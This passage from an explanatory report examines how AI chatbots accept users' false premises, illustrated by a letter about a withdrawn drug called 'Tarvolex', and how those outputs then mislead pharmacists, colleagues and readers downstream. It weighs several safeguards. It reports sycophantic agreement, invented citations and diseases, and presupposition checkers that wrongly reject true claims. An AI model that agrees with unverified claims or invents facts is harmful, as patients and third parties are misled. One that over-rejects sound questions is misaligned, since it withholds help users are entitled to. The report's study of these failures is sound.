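Allaf and Ozcan set the severity categories themselves, and no outside clinician rated the responses. Other reasonable definitions of a serious error give totals between 11.4% and 43.6%. For example, counting invented devices as a risk to treatment raises the total from 13% to 24.8%. The Tarvolex letter shows why this choice is debatable. Under the original rule, an invented product wastes only staff time, but the letter includes an instruction for patients to stop taking a medicine. If the user had misheard the name of a real drug, patients taking a different drug with a similar name might stop taking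 it.

### Whether a clinician would notice

A false detail harms a patient only if several things happen in turn. The probability that they all happen is

P(harm) = P(false detail) × P(model builds on it) × P(reader misses it) × P(patient suffers harm)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The experiments with planted errors estimate only the second. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of questions contain a false detail, the model builds on half of these, clinicians miss 30% of the resulting errors, and one missed error in ten harms a patient. Harm would then follow 3 questions in every 10,000. If clinicians missed 90% of the errors, the figure would be 9 in 10,000, although the model's failure rate would be the same.

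Neither of the last two probabilities has a reliable estimate. The Lancet commentary notes that Omar's larger study did not investigate health outcomes or users' trust in the models. In the orthodontic audit, no clinician acted on the responses and no patient received them. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) reviewed 21 sources on invented content in medical answers. Only five were empirical studies or evaluations of models, and the 21 sources differed too much in design and definitions for the reviewers to combine their figures.

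Some studies have asked clinicians to review models' answers, though the errors in those answers came from the models rather than from users. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* (2025), four experts rated GPT-5's recommendations for cancer patients. The model repeatedly suggested giving zoledronic acid, a drug that strengthens bone, every six months for three years. That schedule exists for osteoporosis, but cancer specialists typically give the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, and generally for no more than two years before reassessing the patient. All four experts recognised the error, though three classified it as incorrect and one as a hallucination. They were specialists asked to find faults, and a busy doctor who wanted a quick answer might be less attentive.

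Clinicians also disagree about what is safe. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared replies to patients that Nigerian health workers wrote with and without help from a GPT model. Clinicians rated the replies written with the model's help as safer, but their agreement on safety was only moderate, between 0.44 and 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers did not specifically tell them to look for invented content, so they might still have given a good rating to a fluent reply that contained some.

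In the study of mouth and jaw radiology, the models' average stated confidence was 41.2 percentage points higher than their accuracy when the prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist. Their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a clinician could not use it to decide which answers to check.

Whether anyone notices a mistake probably also depends on who made it. A doctor who reads a summary of someone else's notes can compare it with the notes or ask the patient. A doctor who typed the wrong test name already believes the test exists, and a detailed explanation of its result gives them little reason to look it up. A patient who describes a misremembered diagnosis to a chatbot at home may have no clinician reading the answer.

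## How outputs mislead people who did not see the conversation

A doctor who types the wrong test name into a chat may later remember typing it, but a colleague who receives only the model's explanation of the result cannot tell which parts came from the doctor and which from the model. A claim can lose its provenance, the record of where it came from, even if its wording stays the same.

### One source that looks like two

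Suppose the user at the medical practice phones a local pharmacist and mentions hearing that the manufacturer of Tarvolex withdrew it yesterday. The pharmacist is not convinced. The user then asks the model for the letter to patients and gets the compliant version, which tells patients to stop taking the medicine. A colleague finds the letter in a shared folder and emails its main paragraph to the pharmacy. The pharmacist now seems to have two sources, the phone call and a written statement from the practice.

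| Text | Reader | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | The model | Where the user heard the news |
| The letter | The colleague | That the user was the only source, and that the model added the instruction to stop treatment |
| The paragraph in the email | The pharmacist | That a model wrote it and nobody checked it |
| The pharmacist's note, "practice confirms withdrawal" | Other pharmacy staff | That the call and the email had the same origin |

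The colleague changed nothing in the paragraph, but it now reads as the practice's own statement. If the colleague sends the email two days later, even the word "yesterday" will be wrong, and a pharmacist looking for the official notice will search under the wrong date.

A more careful reply would help only if the colleague copied the part containing the caution. In the attributing reply, the statement that the model had no record of Tarvolex comes before the letter, so the colleague would not copy it. The blank for the official notice is inside the letter and would reach the pharmacist unless the colleague removed it.

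The user may also forget where the information came from. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot included slight misinformation in its conversations. The participants formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. A user who reread the Tarvolex letter might similarly form a false memory of the manufacturer telling patients to stop treatment.

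Bayes' rule shows how much the pharmacist's mistake matters. At the reporting rates in the earlier example (20% for real withdrawals and 0.1% for false ones), one report raised the probability of a withdrawal to about 67%. Let c be the chance that the second report is a copy of the first. If a copy would arrive whether or not the withdrawal was real, the likelihood ratio of the second report is

[c + (1 − c) × 0.2] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.001]

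A pharmacist who is certain that the email is independent (c = 0) would raise the probability from 67% to 99.8%. With a 10% chance that it is a copy, the probability rises only to 85%, and with a 50% chance only to 71%. Even a modest suspicion of copying should therefore make the email much weaker evidence, but nothing in the email gives the pharmacist a reason to suspect copying.

In this example the pharmacist would probably discover the error, because no stock list contains a drug called Tarvolex. A false report about a real medicine would be harder to catch.

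### Screenshots

A screenshot of a chat leaves out the messages above it, so someone can argue with a model for ten turns and share only the last reply. All 15 models in the UNESCO climate study eventually agreed with false claims, and a screenshot showing only that agreement would look like an unprompted statement.

The news agency AFP fact-checked a ChatGPT exchange that people had offered as proof of chemtrails, the false theory that aircraft trails contain chemicals secretly sprayed on the population. AFP could not reproduce the exchange, which is a good reason to distrust it but does not prove that someone faked it. A model's answers vary partly by chance, and earlier messages, stored memories or a different version of the model could also have changed this one. Even a genuine exchange would be poor evidence for chemtrails, since the user might have supplied the theory.

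People used voice assistants in the same way before ChatGPT existed. PolitiFact's *Chemtrails are not real no matter what Alexa says* examined the claim that Amazon's assistant had confirmed the chemtrail theory. When nobody could reproduce earlier videos of this kind, Amazon explained that customers can record responses that play only on their own devices. Amazon also ran a program that let the public write answers for Alexa to read aloud. A viewer of such a video would hear Alexa's voice but could not tell who had written the words.

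Some screenshots do not show a real page. According to Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News*, the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked ChatGPT for false reports, and the results included a picture of an invented news article open in a web browser. CORRECTIV set out to get fakes, so its test does not show how often people make them. But anyone who received such a picture could paste it into another chat in good faith.

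### Shared links

A shared link can show much more of where a claim came from, depending on how the sender creates it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* explains that a link to a whole chat includes every prompt and reply up to the time of sharing. With such a link, the pharmacist could scroll up from the Tarvolex letter and find the user's claim. If the sender uses the share button on a single reply, the link includes only that reply, so the pharmacist would see only the letter.

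The sender's identity is usually missing as well. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, links to conversations are anonymous by default, and anyone with a link from a personal account can open or forward it. Links from business, education and healthcare workspaces open only for members of the same workspace. Shared conversations can include uploaded files and images, which helps readers see whether a claim came from a document.

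People who have a link to a shared conversation may not see later corrections. A personal-account link shows the conversation only up to when the user created or last updated the link. If the user writes the next morning that the Tarvolex story was false, the pharmacist will not see the correction until the user selects "Update link". Workspace links can include later messages automatically. Once a link is deleted, no one can open it, but a recipient who has already continued the conversation keeps a separate copy.

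If the model took a claim from stored memory, a link to the whole chat may also not show where the claim came from, because the user might not have typed it in that conversation.

### Group chats

In a group chat, people can see a user's claim and the model's response together. OpenAI piloted such chats, and its *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes how the model followed the discussion and decided when to reply. OpenAI is now ending the pilot. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since 9 July 2026, but existing members can still read old messages, and those outside the UK may be able to continue chatting for now.

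WhatsApp's *Meta AI* shows Meta's assistant answering questions in group chats. The Indian fact-checking site Factly, citing WhatsApp's help pages, reports that Meta can access only messages that mention the assistant or that someone deliberately shares with it. The model may therefore receive less of the conversation than the people in the group.

Suppose a member of a group chat asks Meta AI what patients should do now that the manufacturer has withdrawn Tarvolex, and another member replies, "I think that was a joke." Everyone in the group can read the reply, but the assistant does not receive it unless someone mentions the assistant or shares the message with it. Its next answer may again assume that Tarvolex was withdrawn. If a member copies that answer into another group, people there will not see the correction.

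### Asking another model

A pharmacist who doubts the email might paste it into a different chatbot and ask whether the withdrawal is real. The first model received the news as a user's remark, but the second receives a finished paragraph that seems to come from a medical practice, so it has even less chance of identifying the source. If it accepts the paragraph, its answer will look like a third source to the pharmacist.

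AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that users of the social network X routinely ask its built-in assistant, Grok, to check posts in public threads. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, users who turned to a chatbot for verification encountered more falsehoods. Other people reading a thread may take Grok's reply as an independent check on the post.

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began testing chatbots more systematically in February 2026. Just before publishing an article, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question about the claim it covered. Some models wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel, and others accepted AI-generated political banners or a fake council poster as real. Full Fact concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check claims, especially about breaking news.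 These examples show that a second model can endorse a falsehood, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### How readers judge a chatbot's answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust false information and whether giving them a way to check it helps. The 477 participants thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant, but it gave all of them false information. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that this included the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

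The researchers preregistered their plan and combined two conversational styles with four verification conditions, making eight groups. In the more conversational version, the assistant made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies gradually, as if typing. The other version gave instant, impersonal replies, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*. *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that both versions used the same script for the false content and that the claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

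| Verification condition | What the participant could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Baseline |
| Cue only | See a sign of verification but not check | Almost no change in trust |
| Required | Had to check before continuing | Checking lowered credibility and trust |
| Optional | Could check or skip | Lower credibility and trust among those who checked |

McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, while Век describes it as a button that did not work. Both report that the cue alone was not enough. In the optional group, 61 of 122 people checked.

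Participants trusted the more conversational assistant more because it weakened what Liao and Sundar call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of human judgement. The conversational style reportedly raised trust in false answers by making the assistant seem less like a machine, not by making it seem more accurate or objective.

Participants checked only false information, so the verification result cannot show whether checking would reduce their trust in true information. Liao and Sundar measured people's ratings but not whether anyone acted on the advice. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* points out that people can trust AI-generated information in general and still make little use of a particular false claim.

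Unlike these participants, someone who receives a copied paragraph sees no small talk or typing effect, and so may trust it less. But they also have no verification button, and a reader who does not know that a machine wrote the paragraph cannot doubt it for that reason.

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), Anderl, Klein and colleagues asked people to rate the credibility of accurate and partly inaccurate information that seemed to come from a text chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. Participants found the conversational versions more credible. This effect may partly persist when someone shares a chat or screenshot, but it is probably weaker when the output is sent in an email.

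Readers who can check a chatbot's answers do not necessarily check the ones that most need it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, half of which were wrong. In one case, the chatbot's answer was that BlackRock had committed $5 billion to an India-focused fund in 2025, though no firm had. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

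Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, while 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources. People who trusted chatbots more consulted other sources less and were more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

A warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, although it made no significant difference to accuracy. Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy overall, but Yazan and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit only for questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. Consulting ordinary web pages did not measurably help, but the researchers had chosen questions with conflicting or misleading search results, so this does not show that web search is useless in general.

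An AI's agreement can also make a person's opinion more persuasive. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 adults had an online therapy session with a chatbot playing a human doctor, who then consulted an AI system. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed with it, and when the AI disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. Agreement is useful evidence if the AI reached its view separately. But a model that has just read the doctor's opinion may be accommodating it, and a patient who is told only that the AI "agrees" cannot tell which happened.

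### Lawyers and journalists

Court cases show how easily a model's output can pass from one professional to another. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), an American lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and ChatGPT invented court decisions. A second lawyer signed the resulting brief without checking the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The California case Lacey v. State Farm (2025) is closer to the pharmacist's situation. A lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used its contents in a brief without knowing that AI had helped to write it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, initially found the authorities persuasive and discovered the problem only when he looked them up. He ordered the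 firms to pay about $31,000.

Journalists have also passed on material invented by AI. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list from an outside supplier whose writer had used AI. Ten of the 15 recommended books did not exist, though the list credited them to real authors. Neither the newspaper's readers nor its editors had seen the writer's chat. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing AI-generated quotations attributed to the software developer Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh could tell the quotations were false because he had not said those words.

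In most of these cases the model invented the falsehood, so they are evidence that professionals rely on its output, not that users' false claims spread. A user's false claim could be harder to detect. A judge can look up a citation in a legal database, but there may not yet be a reliable record for checking a claim about yesterday's news.

### Why the whole chain is rarely documented

Hardly any documented cases show a model repeating a user's false claim to a third person who then relied on it. The closest example is an experiment with an invented eye disease, "bixonimania", which reached models through the web rather than a conversation. Science and Culture's *Beware of These Two Sources of Bad Medical Advice* (2026) summarises a *Nature* report on the experiment.

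Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues described an invented disease in papers on a preprint site, where researchers post work before formal review. They thanked a professor for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise and stated that the whole article was made up. Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", and Gemini said blue light caused it. ChatGPT suggested it even to users who described the symptoms without naming it. Some researchers also took the disease to be real, which led to at least one retraction.

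The papers remained online with their warnings, so anyone who looked could trace the disease back to its source, but a private chat about Tarvolex leaves no public record. Courts uncover invented citations because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases, while few people have reason to trace a paragraph in an email back to a conversation. The shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare, and no reliable estimate exists of how common they are.

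## Which safeguards help and what they cost

The best time to stop a false claim is before anyone copies the reply. The service can check the user's message before the model answers, and the model can mark claims it has not verified. Once the reply has been copied, readers depend on any warnings left in the text and on their own checks.

### Searching for what the claim depends on

Search can catch a false claim when public sources cover the subject and have had time to report on it. It can't confirm a patient's private diagnosis, and it can miss news that is minutes old or return a hoax page.

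The model's choice of search also matters. Finding no report of Tarvolex's withdrawal would be weak evidence against the claim if the withdrawal was supposed to have just happened. Searching for the medicine itself would be more informative, because regulators publish lists of approved medicines, and one that patients already take should have been listed for some time. Checking the older facts behind a piece of news can expose an invented drug, but it can't show that a real drug's withdrawal was made up.

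Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, which became available to programmers on 24 November 2026. With search enabled, the models can look up evidence in a dedicated medical index and cite what they find. The citations make an answer easier to check, but the index may not yet include a notice issued the day before.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested 500 medical questions and found that grounding, which usually means basing answers on supplied evidence, reduced sycophancy in both single exchanges and longer conversations. The sycophancy rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors, but between 1.8% and 5.5% in the other categories. A hospital that tests a safeguard on one kind of question may therefore misjudge how well it works on another.

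### Checking presuppositions

Presupposition checking aims to catch false premises before the model answers. Usually, the model lists what a question takes for granted, checks each item and corrects any that fail. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, August 2026) measured how such checks affect answers to ordinary questions with true premises.

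Researchers tested five models on four collections of questions. One collection came from search engines and included a query that placed the building of the *Titanic* in Southampton instead of Belfast. Another contained questions about cancer that a model had written and experts had verified.

Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 1 to 5. For a question with a false premise, 5 meant a clear correction with an explanation, and 1 meant ignoring or reinforcing the falsehood. For a question without a false premise, 5 meant a normal answer, and 1 meant wrongly telling the user the question contained a mistake.

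The researchers also examined 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13% of them. They used this share to estimate how each method would perform in ordinary use:

overall score = 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T

F is the average score on questions with false premises, and T is the average score on questions with sound premises. The table applies the formula to Gemini 3 Flash's answers about cancer when it received no outside documents. The two middle columns show how often an answer earned the top grade.

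| Method | False premise fully corrected | Sound question answered normally | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer, no check | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| List the presuppositions, then check each | 57% | 63% | 3.80 |
| PreWoMe, which writes feedback on the presuppositions first | 87% | 55% | 3.75 |
| Prompt tuned only on false premises | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
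| Ask first whether the question has a false premise | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

In almost every setting, methods that caught more false premises did worse on sound questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method overall. In this table, however, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question matches it, because that prompt corrected many more false premises and rarely disrupted answers to sound questions. The two methods also match when their scores are averaged over the four amounts of outside evidence tested.

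On these figures, PreWoMe would beat plain answering only if more than about 37% of questions contained a false premise. The true share is uncertain because the sample had only 100 questions, but it is unlikely to be that high in general use. Wang and colleagues point out that it could be higher in medicine or law, where users often lack expert knowledge. The formula treats a lost point as equally bad whether or not the question contains a false premise. At a share of 13%, PreWoMe would score higher if points lost on false-premise questions counted about four times as much, a reasonable weighting for a letter about stopping medicine.

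The researchers traced the problem to the checking step. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct list of presuppositions from the cancer questions, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. A checker that rejected everything would have caught all 100 false ones. Gemini accepted 74% of true presuppositions based on facts from Wikidata. It usually rejected more true presuppositions when it wrote out its reasoning first.

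Web search did not make Gemini reliable at both correcting false premises and accepting true ones. With search enabled, it accepted only 36 of the 116 true presuppositions about cancer. When it searched before deciding whether a question had a false premise, it answered 99% of the sound questions normally, up from 5%, but fully corrected only 28% of the false premises, about the same as with no check.

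Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, also failed on the cancer questions. After it, Qwen2.5-7B challenged all 100 cancer questions that had no false premise. Every cancer question in its fine-tuning data had contained a false premise, and the examples without one came from a different collection, so the model may have learned only that questions about cancer contain mistakes.

The checking prompt allowed only "true" or "false", so the model had no suitable answer for a claim it could not check. Wang and colleagues found that the checkers often rejected presuppositions they could not verify. Such a checker would probably reject both the Tarvolex story and a real withdrawal announced the same morning, much as Zhang and Stadie's filter discarded nearly half of the genuine recent news. A third option, "cannot tell", would suit recent events better. The model could then continue with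 the task and attribute the claim to the user.

### Turning a statement into a question

Another approach changes how the claim is presented to the model without checking whether it is true. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Ask Don't Tell*, a study of how a user's wording affects sycophancy. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements. The statements differed in how certain the speaker sounded, whether they said "I believe" or "the user believes", and whether they affirmed or denied the point.

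GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions, and two other models graded the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, "I am convinced" produced the most sycophancy, and "I believe" produced more than a plain statement. First-person wording also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes".

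The researchers then tested two ways of turning statements into questions automatically. In one, a separate model rewrote the statement and passed the question to the answering model. In the other, the answering model rephrased the statement itself before replying. Both methods reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Using a separate model worked best, but it required an additional model call.

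Other work also suggests that a simple instruction is unreliable. In *SWAY* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic or be influenced by the user's premise partly helped some models, left others largely unchanged and made some worse. A more specific prompt in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reads, "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree." The one-line caution that helped GPT-5 with invented medical details was also specific, but nobody measured whether it made the model doubt real details too.

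*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) criticises sycophancy scales on which zero is the best possible result, because they cannot show that a model has started to disagree too readily. AISI tested only single exchanges, using artificial prompts that had no clear factual answer, so its results do not show how well rephrasing works on false news.

For Tarvolex, the useful question would be "Did the manufacturer withdraw Tarvolex yesterday?", because "Why did the manufacturer withdraw it?" presupposes the event. If the model answers that it cannot confirm the withdrawal, that answer is in the transcript when it writes the letter. Users can do this themselves by asking whether an event happened before requesting text that depends on it.

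### Attribution, conditions and dates

A model can attribute a claim to the user without deciding whether it is true. It can write "you say that the manufacturer has withdrawn Tarvolex" whether the claim is a hoax, an honest mistake or a genuine event. Attribution therefore suits news after the training cutoff better than any check against learned knowledge. But it doesn't correct a false claim, so it is a poor choice when the model has learned the right answer. If a user says that American doctors still prescribe troglitazone, the model should correct the user.

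When a model says "I cannot confirm this", it should mean that it has found no evidence for the claim beyond the user's word, without suggesting that the claim is false. The statement is more useful if the model explains why it cannot confirm the claim. For example, "I have no search tool in this chat" lets the user know that a search might settle the matter, and "I searched the regulator's site and found no notice" reports an actual check.

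A conditional answer works well when the user wants to know what would follow from a claim. In Madiraju's arithmetic test, "If Jones charges $3 each, the total is $42" would have been helpful and accurate. Conditional wording works less well in a letter to patients, because someone who reads "If the manufacturer has withdrawn your medicine, stop taking it" cannot easily find out whether the condition is true and may stop taking it anyway.

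Stating the date of a reported event makes the claim easier to check later, though it does not show whether the claim is true. If the user wrote on 1 December 2026 that the withdrawal happened "yesterday", the letter should give the reported date as 30 November. The model needs the correct current date to do this. If the system prompt gives an outdated one, the model will replace "yesterday" with a specific but wrong date.

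Attribution also has a drawback, because most of what users say is true and frequent caveats are tiresome. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats that interrupted conversations. This is a sensible aim, but developers have to distinguish unnecessary caveats from those that are the only sign a claim came from the user.

The grading scale used by Wang and colleagues would also discourage attribution. A normal answer with a brief remark about verification would earn 4 on a sound question, and a reply that only questioned a false premise would earn 3. With false premises in 13% of questions, a model that always replied this way would average 3.87 (0.13 × 3 + 0.87 × 4), well below the 4.63 for plain answering. That penalty makes sense for questions with established answers, but not for questions about very recent events, where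 doubt may be the most accurate response.

A practical compromise is for the model to attribute a claim to the user when it is recent, unverified and important to the result. The model need not do this for a remark that it rained this morning, but it should when the claim is the reason for telling patients to stop taking a medicine.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists several ways to limit the damage from a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). An August 2026 revision "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises", according to the release notes. That wording covers the Tarvolex claim, which the model can recognise as unsupported even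 though it cannot show that the claim is false.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

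*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example that comes close to attribution. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an email from an earlier order mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI recommends that the model mention the earlier order and ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It labels replies as bad if they ignore the allergy or add the note without asking. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a similar rule for comparing job offers, under which the model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. Both examples concern facts about the user, not news, but the same practice would show where the Tarvolex claim came from.

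OpenAI also wants a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task seems to be a test. This addresses part of the problem with Gemini 3, which sometimes treated current events as a simulation. But the rule covers only a model's actions, so a model could follow it and still doubt true news.

In its published prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny recent events it cannot verify. Anthropic also has a constitution, a statement of principles for its models. According to thezvi, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules.

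The rule in Anthropic's prompt suits the Tarvolex claim but does not cover text that the model writes for others to send. A model following the rule could decline to confirm the withdrawal in its own words and then draft a letter in which the practice states it as fact.

These documents describe intended behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, but it came out in March, before the August guidance on unsupported premises.

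Models fell short of these aims in independent experiments, although none of the experiments tested the policies directly. The recent models that Luo and colleagues tested usually did not mention that a false document contradicted what they had learned in training. Claude Sonnet 5 also followed most of the invented articles in Zhang and Stadie's forecasting test, though the prompt did not include Anthropic's rule for chats.

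### Labels that survive copying

The pharmacist will see a label only if it is in the paragraph that the colleague copies. The best place for it is in the same sentence as the claim, because wording such as "A member of staff reported on 1 December that..." is harder to remove by accident than a note at the top.

An unfilled blank also helps, because it makes the letter look unfinished. But the draft shouldn't name an authority that nobody has consulted. The letter in the earlier reply that attributed the claim began "According to [official notice and date]", and a hurried colleague could delete the brackets and leave what looks like a reference to a real notice. A label should name the source the model had, which was one message from a member of staff.

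Even a good label only records where a claim came from, and anyone can remove it. Labels also make a text longer and less polished, which gives people a reason to remove them.

### Asking again in a new session

Starting a new session removes the user's claim, their insistence on it and any earlier reply that accepted it. If the model has learned the right answer, this can help a great deal, as it did for Llama 3.2 3B. However, many other models recovered without a new session.

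The user should ask a neutral question that doesn't repeat the claim, with memory turned off. "Is there a medicine called Tarvolex?" is better than "What are the side effects of Tarvolex?" because the second presupposes that the drug exists and may lead the model to invent side effects.

Without search, a model in a new session still has no information about events after its training, so if it says it has no record of a recent withdrawal, that isn't evidence that none happened. Asking again in ten new sessions doesn't help, because every reply comes from the same training. If a new session includes search, any new evidence comes from the search.

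Starting again also removes true information. If the user had described the practice's patients and their other medicines, the model would lose those details along with the false claim.

### Confirmation from a primary source

For the Tarvolex withdrawal, a primary source would be the regulator's notice or the manufacturer. Checking a primary source can catch false claims that the other safeguards miss, including a plausible claim that a real drug has been withdrawn. The user should find the source's telephone number or web address independently, because a forged notice may contain false contact details.

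If the withdrawal is real, checking delays the warning to patients. The practice can reduce the harm from this delay by preparing the letter while someone makes the call, and by pausing new prescriptions in the meantime. A mistaken pause is easy to reverse, but it is much harder to reach every patient who has already received a letter telling them to stop treatment.

A primary source can't confirm everything. A regulator can confirm a withdrawal, but not what a patient remembers being told in a hospital ten years ago. When no better record exists, the text should keep attributing the claim to the patient.

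### The letter rewritten

This version of the Tarvolex letter includes the source, the date and the missing evidence in its body and omits the compliant letter's instruction to stop treatment.

When a user asks for a document based on a claim the AI system can't verify, the system can mark the claim as unverified in the draft and tell staff to replace it. Suppose a member of staff at a medical practice reports on 1 December 2026 that the manufacturer of Tarvolex withdrew it the day before because of liver injury, and asks for a letter to patients. The system has no official notice and no record of a medicine with this name. It can still draft the letter, putting the report in brackets labelled "unverified" and noting that it received no advice on whether patients should stop treatment. A line at the top says the letter is not for patients until a member of staff has replaced every passage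 in brackets. This safeguard gives staff more work: they must replace the report with the facts, date and reference number from the official notice, copy the treatment advice from the notice or ask the responsible clinician, add the practice's telephone number, and record who checked the letter against the notice and when.

If the colleague emails only the main paragraph, the pharmacist will see that the report came from one member of staff and that the model had no official notice. The pharmacist can ask whether this is the same person who telephoned earlier. The date shows which day's notices to search, and the pharmacist will see that nobody has added a reference number yet.
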